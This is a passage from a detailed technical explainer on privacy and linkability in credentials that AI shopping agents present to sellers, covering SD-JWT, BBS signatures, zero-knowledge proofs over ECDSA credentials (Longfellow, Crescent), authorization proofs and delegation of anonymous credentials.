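Layer 1 of Verifiable Intent contains the public key of Ana's device. A seller needs this key to check layer 2, so the assistant can withhold her email address but not the key. If layer 1 stays the same for a year and Ana makes two purchases a week, about 104 purchases will contain the same key. As with any reused SD-JWT, companies that share their records could match these purchases. The short lifetimes of layers 2 and 3 limit what a thief can do with a stolen order, but they don't prevent this matching, because every new order depends on the same layer 1.

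Neither Mastercard's overview of the format nor AP2's authorization and privacy rules require a fresh copy of layer 1, or a fresh device key, for each purchase. A system could therefore follow the published rules and still give every seller the same key. The conclusion that Ana's purchases would be linkable is an inference from the formats and lifetimes. The rules don't forbid banks from issuing batches of single-use credentials, and Oliver refers implementers to the privacy advice in RFC 9901, which describes them.

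This could easily happen in AP2's own example, where the user discloses the last four card digits, the card network and a unique credential number from a payment credential that is valid for more than six years. The values are only illustrative. If a bank has two million customers with evenly spread card numbers, the last four digits alone reduce Ana's anonymity set to about 200 people (2,000,000 ÷ 10,000), and the credential number reduces it to one.

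Delegation also makes batches harder to use. Each grant contains the hash of one bank credential, so each new credential needs a new grant signed by the phone. If the assistant proved its authority to 40 recipients a day, the phone would have to sign 40 grants a day, and some phones would ask Ana for her fingerprint each time. Signing all 40 grants with one signature would avoid the repeated prompts, but every recipient would then see the same signature and the same list of hashes. The assistant also needs a new key for each grant, because recipients could otherwise link the orders by its public key.

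AP2's purchase flow considerably reduces the number of fresh credentials and grants Ana needs. The seller asks for a mandate only at checkout, so the assistant can compare prices at 40 companies without showing any of them a mandate. Ana would need a fresh credential and grant only for each purchase, perhaps two a week.

AP2 also has an option in which Ana needs no credential of her own. The company that provides her assistant shows her the mandate and, once she approves it, signs it with the company's key. If the company also gives the assistant a new key for each purchase, the signing keys don't distinguish Ana from its other customers. However, the seller has only the company's assurance that a human approved the order, and must decide separately whether to trust each agent provider. The company can also keep a record of every mandate it signs for her.

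### Agent cards describe the agent

An SD-JWT can also describe an agent, a use that is easy to confuse with a user's grant. *SD Agent*, a Cisco draft (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), proposes encoding A2A's Agent Cards as SD-JWTs. A registry of agents signs the card, and the agent named on it decides which of its skills, addresses and login methods to disclose. The translation agent might tell everyone that it translates contracts but show the address of its diagnostic service only to its operator's staff.

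Such a card would help with a weakness of ordinary Agent Cards because a registry, not just the operator, vouches for its contents. It also contains the agent's public key, so Ana's assistant could use the translation agent's card to find the right key for the proofreading grant. But like an ordinary Agent Card, it contains nothing about a user, a task or a spending limit, so it can't replace Ana's grant.

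Presenting a card could even make Ana easier to trace. Nandakumar and Jennings require each agent to have a permanent identifier, which the agent can't hide and which stays the same when the registry issues a new card. If Ana is the only person who uses her assistant, its identifier would distinguish her from every other customer, however often her phone replaced the bank credential. The identifier of a translation service with thousands of clients would reveal nothing about any of them. Nandakumar and Jennings list unlinkable presentations among the benefits of their design and suggest using different salts to achieve them, but the permanent identifier would still link an agent's presentations.

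## How do BBS signatures avoid leaving a traceable signature?

With BBS signatures, Ana's phone keeps the issuer's signature hidden from verifiers. Each time she uses her credential, the phone sends the claims she wants to show and a new zero-knowledge proof that it has the signature. The proofs look unrelated to one another, so she can use one credential where SD-JWT needed a batch.

The BBS scheme is named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who described it in 2004 as part of a protocol for group signatures. The current specification is *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), which reviews cryptography for use on the internet.

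### One signature over ten messages

Suppose Ana's bank issues a BBS credential for purchases through agents. It contains ten messages: her name, date of birth, account number, country, identity check, email address, postcode, phone number, account type (personal or business) and a limit of €60 per purchase. The translation agent needs to see only the country, the identity check and the account type. Ana's phone makes the proofs, because an assistant with the signature and all ten messages could disclose any of them.

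BBS does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Adding two points gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding that many copies of it together. Multiplication is fast even when the number has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the result.

The bank turns each message into a number by hashing it, then calculates two points:

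B = P₁ + d·Q₁ + m₁·H₁ + m₂·H₂ + … + m₁₀·H₁₀

A = B ÷ (sk + e)

The signature is the pair (A, e). The other symbols are:

- m₁ to m₁₀, the ten messages as numbers;
- P₁, Q₁ and H₁ to H₁₀, fixed public points, with one H for each position in the list;
- d, a hash of the bank's public key, the public points and a header, which is a short text that the bank attaches and every verifier sees;
- sk, the bank's secret key;
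- e, a number that the bank gets by hashing sk, the messages and d.

Division here means multiplying by an inverse modulo a fixed 255-bit prime. Only the bank can do this division, because nobody else knows sk. If Ana changed a message, B would change and A would no longer match it.

Anyone who has the signature and all ten messages can check them against the bank's public key, W = sk·P₂, where P₂ is a fixed point in a second group of points. The check uses a pairing, a function h that takes one point from each group and returns a value in a third group:

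h(A, W) · h(e·A − B, P₂) = 1

A pairing lets a multiplier move from one input to the other, so h(A, sk·P₂) equals h(sk·A, P₂). It also turns sums of points into products of results. The left side therefore equals h(sk·A + e·A − B, P₂). In a valid signature, (sk + e)·A equals B, so the first input is zero and the result is 1. The check confirms that the bank used its secret key, without anyone else needing to know it.

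### A proof in four steps

The translation agent can't run this check, because it doesn't have the seven hidden messages. Sending it A and e would also let it recognize Ana the next time. Her phone instead proves that it knows a signature and a set of messages that would pass:

1. The phone disguises the signature. It picks two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and calculates D = r₂·B, Ā = r₁r₂·A and B̄ = r₁·D − e·Ā.
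2. It picks a random mask for each of ten secret numbers: the seven hidden messages, e, r₁ and the inverse of r₂. From the masks, D, Ā and the public points it calculates two further points, T₁ and T₂.
3. It hashes all five points with d, the disclosed messages and the details of the order. The result is a number called the challenge, c. For each secret, the phone then calculates a response, which is the mask plus c times the secret (minus for r₁ and the inverse of r₂).
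4. It sends D, Ā, B̄, the ten responses and c. The translation agent uses them to recalculate T₁ and T₂, repeats the hash and makes sure that the result is c. It also checks that h(Ā, W) equals h(B̄, P₂).

The pairing check in step 4 succeeds because B̄ equals sk·Ā when the phone starts from a real signature. The responses show that the hidden and disclosed messages together produce the B that the bank signed. To fake the responses, a phone without the secrets would have to know c before choosing T₁ and T₂, but c is a hash of those points.

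The mask hides the message in the response. In an example with small numbers, if the message is 60, the mask is 1,000 and the challenge is 7, the response is 1,000 + 7 × 60 = 1,420. A message of 50 with a mask of 1,070 would give the same response, so the translation agent can't tell which message the phone had.

The masks must be new and unpredictable each time. If the phone reused the mask 1,000 with a challenge of 9, the response would be 1,540, and the translation agent could calculate (1,540 − 1,420) ÷ (9 − 7) = 60. Looker and colleagues warn that a poor source of random numbers can reveal the hidden messages or the signature.

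### Why the bank can't recognize its own signature

The bank knows its secret key and may have kept A, e and all ten messages for every customer. Suppose the translation company gives the bank Ana's proof and asks who made it.

To the bank, every customer whose credential matches the three disclosed messages is an equally likely source of the proof. For each matching customer's signature, exactly one pair of values for r₁ and r₂ would have produced the proof's Ā and D, and exactly one set of masks would then have produced its responses. Ana's phone chose all these numbers at random, so each customer's set of values was as likely as any other's. B̄ doesn't narrow down the customers either, because it equals sk·Ā for all of them.

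The same reasoning applies when one company compares two orders or two companies compare their files. A single BBS credential therefore provides all four kinds of unlinkability in RFC 9901, including the one SD-JWT can't provide, which must hold even if the verifier gives the issuer everything it received.

However, this guarantee covers only the proof, not the claims Ana discloses with it. Looker and colleagues describe three ways the bank could also make her traceable, by accident or on purpose.

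The header is the most obvious risk, since Ana can't withhold it. The draft requires the bank to use the same header for many customers, so the bank has to round any expiry date in it, as with the timestamps in a batch of SD-JWTs.

The length of the proof also reveals how many messages the bank signed, just as the number of hashes can in an SD-JWT. The draft recommends padding every list to a common length with unused values such as 0, instead of adding decoys. It also recommends keeping the messages in a constant order, because the translation agent sees the position of each message that Ana discloses.

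The bank could also identify Ana by creating a separate signing key for her, since her proofs would verify only with that key. Her phone can't detect this from its own credential. It has to check whether other customers see the same key. Looker and colleagues refer to methods for this that were developed for Privacy Pass, another privacy protocol.

### 80 bytes to store, 496 bytes to send

The signature consists of one point in the first group and one number. In the draft's recommended settings, the point takes 48 bytes and the number takes 32, so the signature is 80 bytes long no matter how many messages the bank signs.

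A proof contains three points, four numbers and one more number for each hidden message. With seven hidden messages, its size is:

3 × 48 + 4 × 32 + 7 × 32 = 496 bytes

That size does not include the three disclosed messages or the header. The proof would be 592 bytes long if all ten messages were hidden and 272 bytes if all ten were disclosed.

BBS requires more computation from the phone and the translation agent than SD-JWT does. Looker and colleagues don't report proving or verifying times, which would depend on the processor and the software library, but their formulas give the number of slow operations on each side. Without optimizations, Ana's phone multiplies points 25 times per proof, or 14 times if it has stored B from an earlier one. The translation agent multiplies points 16 times and calculates two pairings. It also has to check that the points it receives belong to the right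 group, because an attacker might otherwise be able to forge a proof.

### Tying the proof to one order

Ana's phone can include any text in the hash that produces the challenge. The draft calls this text the presentation header. For the translation, the header could contain the translation agent's identifier, a nonce the agent has just sent, and a hash of the €48 order.

If someone changed the order to €58, the hash the translation agent computes would no longer match c, and the proof would fail. The presentation header therefore works as a message signed by Ana's phone, although the proof contains none of her keys.

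As with a key-binding token, the translation agent still has to check the presentation header against its own records. An agent that can't send a nonce in advance must have another way to make sure that nobody has used the presentation header before. The phone must put new random text in each proof, because a company that saw the same text in two proofs could link them.

### A secret that the bank never sees

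A basic BBS proof shows that its maker knows a signature and the signed messages. The bank knows both too, so a dishonest employee, or a thief who copied the bank's database, could make proofs indistinguishable from Ana's.

Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *Blind BBS Signatures*, remove this weakness by having the bank sign a secret that only the phone knows:

1. Ana's phone picks a secret number x and a random number s. It calculates C = x·J₁ + s·Q₂, where J₁ and Q₂ are further public points.
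2. It sends C to the bank with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows x and s. For one secret, C and the proof take up 144 bytes.
3. The bank checks the proof, adds C to the B that it calculated from its own ten messages, and signs the total.

C is a commitment, which fixes a value without revealing it. For any x that the bank might guess, some value of s would give the same C, so the bank learns nothing about x. The finished signature is still 80 bytes long. In each later proof, the phone treats x and s as two more hidden messages, which add 64 bytes. A thief who has the signature and the bank's ten messages but not x and s can't make a proof, even one that discloses only Ana's country.

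Blind signing can also let the bank add a restriction to a credential without seeing what the restriction is. For example, Ana could have the bank blindly sign the translation company's name, then disclose that name to the company later. If the credential were stolen, it would be useless at other companies that required their own name in it.

Blind signing isn't suitable for facts that the bank is supposed to vouch for, because Ana could get the bank to sign any country or identity check she chose. Blind messages use different public points from the bank's own messages, so the translation agent can tell which messages the bank has seen.

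### A key that stays in the phone's security chip

If the secret x is in the phone's ordinary memory, malware could copy it. Many phones have a security chip that creates a private key, signs with it and never releases it. Such a chip is difficult to combine with a BBS proof, because the phone's software normally needs the masks for all the hidden messages to calculate the challenge. A chip can't reveal the random number it uses for a signature, since anyone with this number could work out the private key.

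The slides *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS*, which Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues (2026) presented to the CFRG in July, describe a way round this. The bank includes K, the public key of Ana's chip, in the total it signs. For each proof, the phone picks a random number ρ and disguises the key as K′ = K + ρ·H₀, where H₀ is the public point from which the chip made K. With ρ as a hidden message, the BBS proof shows that K′ is a disguised version of the key in the credential.

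The chip signs the challenge with its private key, using a standard Schnorr signature, which is a simple type of elliptic-curve signature. The phone then adds ρ times the challenge to the result, which makes the signature valid for K′ instead of K. The translation agent checks the signature with K′. The next agent receives a different K′, so the chip's key doesn't link the two orders.

This method needs a chip that can use H₀ in place of its normal base point, and a signature type that other software can adjust in this way. The standard format for Schnorr proofs, RFC 8235, doesn't allow the adjustment. Bernstein and colleagues had also not decided which hash function the chip should use or whether a credential may include more than one device key, and had not yet added the method to the draft.

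Another design works with the security chips already in people's phones. In *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026), the issuer can include an ordinary ECDSA P-256 key, which these chips commonly support, among the signed messages. Disclosing this key would make every order linkable, so the phone has to prove that the key signed the request without revealing the key or its signature. This requires a further zero-knowledge proof, which Bernstein and colleagues leave to a separate draft.

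### Proving "at least €48"

Basic BBS gives Ana's phone the same choice as SD-JWT: it can show the €60 limit or hide it. Kalos and Bernstein add a third option, to commit to the message. The phone calculates

C = s·Y₀ + 60·Y₁

where Y₀ and Y₁ are public points and s is a new random number. The BBS proof then shows that C contains the tenth message in Ana's credential. The translation agent still doesn't know the limit, but it has a point to which the phone can attach other proofs. Each such commitment adds 80 bytes to the BBS proof, apart from a few fields for lengths and positions.

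To show that the limit covers the price, the phone attaches a range proof. One common method works like this:

1. The phone and the translation agent each subtract 48·Y₁ from C. The result is a commitment to 60 − 48 = 12.
2. The phone writes 12 in binary with ten digits, 0000001100, and commits to each digit separately.
3. It proves that each of these commitments contains 0 or 1, and that together the digits make up the number from step 1.

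Ten binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 1,023. The translation agent therefore knows that the limit is between €48 and €1,071. If the limit were €40, the difference would be −8. In arithmetic modulo a 255-bit prime, −8 becomes a number far too large for ten binary digits, so the proof would fail.

An equality proof uses the same kind of commitment. Suppose Ana has a BBS credential from her bank and one from her employer, both containing her tax number, and a seller wants proof that both belong to the same person. Her phone commits to the tax number in each credential and subtracts one commitment from the other. If the numbers are equal, they cancel and only a multiple of Y₀ remains. The phone proves that it knows the multiplier without showing the seller the tax number.

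Bormann's draft provides a container for such additions, called sub-proofs. Each sub-proof connects to the main BBS proof through a commitment, so developers can add new types without redesigning the signature. Bernstein and colleagues list range proofs, device keys, revocation and pseudonyms among the extensions that the EU's digital identity wallet will need. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes pseudonyms that let a company recognize a returning customer.

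The bank must prepare for range proofs when it signs the credential. BBS normally hashes each message, and the hash of "60" is a huge number that doesn't show whether the limit is above 48. The bank must therefore sign the number 60 itself, and all parties must agree on which messages are signed as numbers and which as hashes.

The phone also has to keep s secret. If the translation agent obtained s, it could subtract s·Y₀ from C and try every whole-euro limit up to €1,000 until one matched.

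A range proof can show that Ana's limit covers the exact price, whereas the five alternative grants in SD-JWT revealed that she would pay at least €50. But a seller could ask for proofs of €48, €55, €60 and €61 in turn and learn her limit when the last one failed. Ana's phone can prevent this by giving a proof only for the price in a firm offer.

### What a quantum computer could break

BBS signatures resist forgery only if it is hard to find the number by which a point on the curve was multiplied. Looker and colleagues put the recommended curve's strength against ordinary computers at about 117 bits in one passage and about 126 in another. Even at the lower figure, an attack would take roughly 10³⁵ operations.

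A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the bank's secret key from its public key. Whoever controlled the computer could then forge credentials for customers who don't exist and make proofs that pass every check. Commitments would also become unreliable, because an attacker could pass off a €10 limit as €60. The translation agent could therefore not trust any new proof.

Old proofs would stay private, because every customer who matches the disclosed messages is an equally likely source of Ana's proof, however much computing power an attacker has. If the translation company kept her proof from October 2026 and bought a quantum computer 20 years later, it still couldn't extract her name or her limit from the proof, even with the bank's secret key. But the company might have trouble using the proof as evidence in a dispute, because by then anyone with such a computer could have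 made it.

This protection applies to proofs but not to the signature on Ana's phone. Someone who stole the signature could use the pairing check to test guesses about the ten messages, even without a quantum computer.

Quantum computers also threaten the elliptic-curve signatures that issuers commonly use for SD-JWTs. An issuer could replace them with quantum-resistant signatures and keep the rest of the SD-JWT format. BBS has no such easy replacement, because the disguised signature, the hidden messages and the pairing check all depend on the same algebra.

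## Can a zero-knowledge proof hide an ordinary signed credential?

Ana's bank can give her unlinkable proofs without adopting BBS, by continuing to sign credentials with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm. The credential stays on her phone, which sends the translation agent a zero-knowledge proof that the bank signed the credential and that its spending limit covers the price. The agent never receives the signature, the list of hashes or the phone's public key, which are the values that make an SD-JWT traceable. Ana can therefore reuse one credential, and the bank can't recognize her proof even if the translation company hands it over.

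Paquin (2024), who co-wrote Microsoft's Crescent library for such proofs, points out that BBS requires new standards, software and integration work while the industry is already preparing for quantum-resistant cryptography. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) calls schemes built on special signatures "dedicated" and those that work with any signature scheme "generic". Generic schemes were mostly theoretical until general-purpose proofs became much faster over the past decade.

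### Ana's statement in full

Suppose the bank puts the ten claims from the BBS example into an ordinary SD-JWT, including the limit of €60 per purchase. The proof has these inputs:

| Public inputs, which the translation agent sees | Private inputs, which stay on the phone |
|---|---|
| the bank's public key, PK | the signed token, M, and the bank's signature, σ |
| the recipient and its nonce | the limit, ℓ = 6,000 cents, and its salt, s |
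| the price, p = 4,800 cents | the phone's public key, K |
| the current time, t | the phone's signature on this order, τ |

Ana's phone proves that it knows private inputs for which all six of these statements are true:

1. σ is a valid signature on M under PK.
2. M contains the hash of a disclosure made up of s, the name `limit_eur_cents` and the value ℓ.
3. The expiry time in M is later than t.
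4. M names K as the key of the credential's holder.
5. τ is a valid signature under K on the recipient, the nonce and p.
6. ℓ is at least p.

The country, identity check and account type, which Ana does disclose, would be further public inputs, each with its own hash check.

Statements 4 and 5 provide key binding. The private key can't leave the security chip, so the phone can't use it as an input to the proof. Instead, the chip signs a fresh nonce for each order, as Celi, Lehmann and colleagues describe in *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding* (2026). The proof then shows that the signature is valid without revealing it. The chip must also sign the price. Otherwise, malware on the phone could attach the chip's signature to a price Ana never saw.

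The translation agent must compare the public inputs with its own records. If it accepted whatever time the phone supplied, the phone could use yesterday's date to make a credential that expired this morning appear valid.

### Two kilobytes, a million equations

Developers first have to turn the six statements into a circuit, because proof systems of this kind don't run ordinary software. A circuit is a fixed list of additions and multiplications, usually modulo a large prime. Each equation in the list is called a constraint, and the proof shows that the phone has private inputs that satisfy all of them.

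SHA-256 is inefficient to express in this form. A processor can combine two 32-bit words bit by bit in a single step, but a circuit typically treats each bit as a separate number, so the "exclusive or" of two bits a and b becomes a + b − 2ab. SHA-256 repeats operations like this over 64 rounds for every 64-byte block of input, which takes nearly 30,000 constraints in a common type of circuit. A two-kilobyte token fills 33 blocks once padded, so hashing it takes about a million constraints.

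Parsing takes a lot of computation because a circuit has the same equations for every customer. It can't stop reading once it reaches the expiry date, as an ordinary program can, or jump to a position that depends on Ana's data. A simple circuit has to include all 2,048 bytes in the calculation to pick out one at a hidden position. It must also decode the token's text and check that the bytes it found belong to the right field.

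Checking the signature can also take a lot of computation. ECDSA uses arithmetic modulo one prime and many proof systems use another, so a circuit may have to split each large number into pieces and emulate ECDSA's arithmetic on them.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

If a developer leaves out a constraint, honest customers notice nothing, but a dishonest one may be able to prove something false.

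Without statement 2, the circuit would still check the bank's signature on the token and compare ℓ with the price, but nothing would connect ℓ to the token. Someone with a €60 limit could set ℓ to 1,000,000 cents and order a €9,000 translation. The proof would be valid, and the translation agent couldn't see the invented limit because the proof hides ℓ.

The circuit must also check the claim's name, not just that the bank signed the number. Otherwise, Ana's phone could use the disclosure for her account number, 44710932, and the circuit would read it as a limit of €447,109.32.

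Units can cause errors even when the bank has signed every field, because a circuit compares numbers without knowing what they measure:

| Limit in the credential | Price in the proof | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 cents | 4,800 cents | 6,000 ≥ 4,800 | correctly accepts €48 |
| 60 euros | 4,800 cents | 60 ≥ 4,800 | wrongly rejects €48 |
| 6,000 cents | 5,999 euros | 6,000 ≥ 5,999 | wrongly accepts €5,999 |

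Ana would soon complain about the rejected order, but she might not notice the €5,999 one until she saw her bank statement. Naming the claim `limit_eur_cents` prevents both errors if the circuit checks the name and the translation agent enters its price in euro cents. The comparison also needs a range check, as in BBS.

### Longfellow's proofs without a trusted setup

Longfellow-ZK is software that Google released in early 2025, based on a design by its researchers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat. It works with mdocs, the ISO format for mobile driving licences, which contain salted hashes of claims, like SD-JWTs. According to Frigo (2025), the circuit verifies the issuer's ECDSA signature on the hash of the mdoc and the security chip's ECDSA signature on a record of the session that includes the verifier's nonce. Mohnblatt reports that Google Wallet uses the design for age checks.

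In *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat (2025) assumed that a small device, such as a phone, would make the proof and a large website would check it. They therefore tried to minimize the device's work, aiming for about a megabyte of code and data and less than half a gigabyte of memory, and accepted larger proofs in return.

The first main component, sumcheck, lets the phone prove the total of a very long list of values without the translation agent adding them up. Longfellow uses such totals to show that the circuit's calculations are correct. For example, if f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the total is 11.

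1. The phone adds the formulas for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5x + 3.
2. The agent tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
3. The agent picks a random x, say 4, for which 5x + 3 is 23.
4. The phone sends f(4, y), which is 7y + 8. The agent tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 23.
5. The agent picks a random y, say 5, for which 7y + 8 is 43. It calculates f(4, 5) itself and also gets 43.

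A phone that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a number chosen at random from an enormous range almost always exposes the false formula. Each round halves the list, so a million values need only about 20 rounds. In practice, the phone gets the random numbers by hashing what it has produced so far, which lets it send the whole proof in one message.

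These formulas could reveal Ana's data, so the phone commits to them instead of sending them. It uses the second component, Ligero, to prove that the hidden formulas would pass the agent's checks. Ligero arranges the hidden values in a table and adds random ones. It then extends each row with an error-correcting code, which spreads any false value across most of the row. The phone commits to the columns by hashing them and opens a small random selection. A false table would almost certainly fail in at least one open column. The random values keep the open columns from revealing anything about Ana.

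Ligero could prove the circuit directly, but the sumcheck record is much smaller than the circuit. eid-privacy (2025), a blog on electronic identity, cites a speed-up of about 20 times for SHA-256 from combining sumcheck with Ligero.

Neither component needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates shared parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys the numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Longfellow needs only a public hash function, so no such secret exists. Frigo and shelat considered trusted parameters "difficult/impossible" to arrange for digital identity because coordinating people and standards takes so much effort.

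eid-privacy reports that an mdoc age proof covering both signatures takes 1.17 seconds to generate and 0.68 seconds to verify on a Pixel 6 Pro phone. Most of the computation comes from the credential's format. The proof is about 300 kilobytes, roughly 600 times the size of Ana's 496-byte BBS proof. A translation agent that verified one proof at a time at the phone's speed could handle about 88 orders a minute, though a server should handle more.

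These figures don't cover Ana's spending limit. In November 2025, eid-privacy found no easy way to write new Longfellow circuits for other statements or credential formats, and support for JSON Web Tokens was unfinished. AP2's mandates are SD-JWTs, so using Longfellow for them would take specialist work. But the company Trail of Bits had reviewed Longfellow's security, and Longfellow's developers had fixed the high-severity problems.

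eid-privacy also classes Longfellow as post-quantum. That describes the proof system but not the bank's ECDSA signature, which an attacker with a quantum computer could still forge.

### Crescent's reusable proof

Crescent does most of the work before Ana buys anything. It supports both JSON Web Tokens and mobile driving licences, and Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* stresses that issuers don't have to update their systems. It has three stages:

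1. A trusted party, or several parties together, generates the parameters for each circuit.
2. Ana's phone checks her credential inside the circuit once and stores the resulting proof.
3. For each order, the phone disguises the stored proof and adds whatever the order requires.

The stored proof uses Groth16, a system whose proofs consist of three points on an elliptic curve. Sellers could recognize the points if the phone sent the same ones every time, but the phone can change them before sending. The verifier's check uses a pairing of the first two points, so the phone can multiply one by a random number and divide the other by the same number without changing the result. A second random number disguises the third point. The new proof is also valid, and making it takes far less work than generating a proof from scratch.

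Crescent can also produce commitments to hidden claims, like those in the BBS extension. The phone can attach a range proof for the spending limit to one of these commitments without rebuilding the main circuit. For key binding, the phone commits to its public key and uses another proof system, Spartan, which needs no trusted setup, to show that this key verifies a fresh signature from the security chip.

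The table uses eid-privacy's figures from November 2025:

| | Longfellow | Crescent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted parameters | none | 500 MB to 1.1 GB |
| Preparation per credential | none | 20 to 30 s for an SD-JWT, 140 s for a mobile driving licence |
| Each presentation | 1.17 s | about 1 s |
| Verification | 0.68 s | under 1 s |
| Data sent to the verifier | about 300 KB | 1 to 15 KB |
| Test device | Pixel 6 Pro phone | Intel Xeon workstation |
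| Outside security review | yes | no |

The preparation times come from a workstation and leave out key binding, so they don't show how long Ana's phone would need.

Even on these favourable figures, preparation saves little time per presentation. For 40 presentations, Crescent needs at least 20 + 40 × 1 = 60 seconds, while Longfellow needs 40 × 1.17 ≈ 47. Crescent's advantages are that the preparation happens before the purchase, developers can extend the proofs more easily, and the proofs are smaller. Forty Crescent proofs take up at most 600 kilobytes, compared with about 12 megabytes for Longfellow.

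In exchange, every translation company has to trust Crescent's setup. Someone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge a proof that a non-existent customer had a credential from Ana's bank. Crescent's proof also lacks the resistance to quantum attacks that Longfellow's has.

### A delegated credential is not proof that an order is allowed

The policy in Ana's statement only compares the price with the limit, but real policies may depend on more. Her employer might let her assistant buy translations but forbid it to send confidential contracts outside the EU. A valid grant for "translations up to €60" would then not show whether a €48 order was allowed.

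Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, make this distinction the basis of a formal model. Delegation evidence shows that a user transferred authority to an agent. What they call authorization evidence shows that one specific request satisfies the policy in force. They define it as a relation with four parts, all of which must hold:

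R = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

BindPrincipal requires the agent to know the secret behind its public identifier, so that another agent can't reuse the proof. BindRequest ties the proof to a hash of the exact request. BindContext does the same for circumstances such as the risk level or the state of the session. SatisfyPolicy requires the request, the context and the agent's private attributes to pass the stated version of the policy. A gateway, the server that checks the proof, separately rejects old timestamps and reused nonces.

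However, the relation as written doesn't require anyone to have signed the private attributes, although a policy could check for the bank's signature. Without that check, if the policy compares a price with a limit among those attributes, an agent could invent the limit, just as it could in a circuit without statement 2. The agent's identifier is also public, so reusing it would link the assistant's orders even if the attributes stayed hidden.

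The prototype uses Groth16 and implements only part of the model. Its proofs cover an agent's secret, a plan of action and a fixed policy, and the gateway prevents replay. The prototype has no context binding and no public input for the policy's version. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list test cases such as a wrong secret, an altered request and a reused nonce, but they don't report a result for each. They haven't tested a chain of several agents, compared other proof systems or had the circuit independently audited.

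In 20 runs of one configuration on a desktop computer, making a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, both including software startup. The proof was 805 bytes.

The paper describes binding the proof to the request by checking inside the circuit that the SHA-256 hash of the hidden plan matches the public one. But the circuit has only 531 constraints, and a standard SHA-256 circuit needs nearly 30,000 for a single block, so the prototype probably calculates the hash elsewhere. If so, an agent could pass the policy check with a €48 plan and attach the hash of a €480 one. The timings would also be of little use for estimating how long it takes to prove Ana's statement, which needs a million constraints for hashing the token alone.

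Even a complete implementation would prove only that the agent requested something permitted. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that the software may then do something else, or that circumstances may change between the check and the action. They suggest trusted hardware or signed execution records as possible remedies. The risk is smaller for Ana's order because the translation agent both checks the proof and does the work, so it can compare the contract it receives with the request it approved.

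## Can an anonymous credential be handed from one agent to the next?

Cryptographers have known since 2006 how to pass an anonymous credential down a chain of holders, but the designs closest to Ana's needs are a 2026 prototype and an unfinished specification. The first practical anonymous credentials were designed to prevent this kind of handover.

### A credential that punishes lending

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) described a credential that its owner could show any number of times without involving the issuer or making the uses linkable. Such a credential is easy to abuse because a news site, for example, that can't tell its subscribers apart can't detect that one of them has lent a subscription to a hundred friends.

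Camenisch and Lysyanskaya therefore wanted to make lending a credential risky for its owner. Earlier researchers had proposed tying the credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account, so that a borrower would also gain access to the account. Not everyone has such a key, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya added all-or-nothing sharing, in which a friend who can use one credential once can use all of them. They did this with circular encryption. Each of the user's secret keys encrypts another, in a loop, so anyone who obtains one key can decrypt the rest.

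If Ana lent her credential to an assistant, she would have to trust it, like the friend, with every credential she has, just to let it buy one translation. She can instead give limited rights to the assistant's own key, as with an SD-JWT grant. Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest (1998) proposed something similar for travellers in *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*. The user leaves the main key at home and gives only some of its rights to a second key on the laptop, in case somebody steals the laptop. In these schemes, users can safely delegate to their own new keys but not to other people, so a system can allow delegation and still deter lending.

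### Three places to keep the secrets

Suppose Ana has the BBS credential with ten messages and a limit of €60 per purchase. The damage a compromised assistant can do depends largely on where she keeps the credential's secrets.

Ana's phone could make every proof. The assistant would send the phone the translation agent's identifier, nonce and price, and the phone would check them against her rules and return a proof for that order alone. The phone could also count orders and refuse a second translation. A compromised assistant could still request a proof for the wrong contract, but it couldn't use that proof with another seller. However, the phone would have to be on and connected whenever the assistant buys something.

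If the assistant instead carries a copy of the signature, the ten messages and any secret the phone added, it can work while the phone is off, but it can also tell any seller Ana's name. A thief who copied the secrets could order from 100 sellers at €60 each, or €6,000, and the sellers couldn't tell that the orders came from one credential, because unlinkability protects the thief as well as Ana. Her bank might notice if the payments came from her account. This arrangement doesn't work if the credential depends on a key in the phone's security chip.

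The third possibility is a separate credential for the task. The assistant creates its own key and receives the right to have one contract translated for up to €60 before 18:00 today. If someone takes over the assistant, they can't use this credential to prove Ana's name or buy a train ticket, but they can place several €60 orders before it expires. *Single Use Delegatable Signatures Based on Smart Contracts* (2021) notes that the delegation schemes it surveys don't limit how often someone can use a delegated right. Software alone can't enforce such a limit, because anyone can copy a program and run it again.

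| | Phone makes each proof | Assistant carries the secrets | Assistant has a task credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trace Ana through the proofs? | nobody | nobody, unless the assistant discloses identifying claims | depends on who issues the credential |
| Who can overspend? | nobody, if the phone counts orders | the assistant, or anyone who copies the secrets | the assistant, by reusing the €60 right |
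| What can a compromised assistant do? | request bad orders while the phone answers | act as Ana wherever the credential works | place bad translation orders until 18:00 |

The first row covers only the proofs. In all three arrangements, the company that runs the assistant can see what it orders.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also designed a one-show credential. If a user shows it twice, the verifier can then use all of that user's pseudonyms and credentials. This penalty might deter a person, but an assistant that made a second proof after a network error could accidentally let the translation company impersonate Ana. Limits based on nullifiers are less severe.

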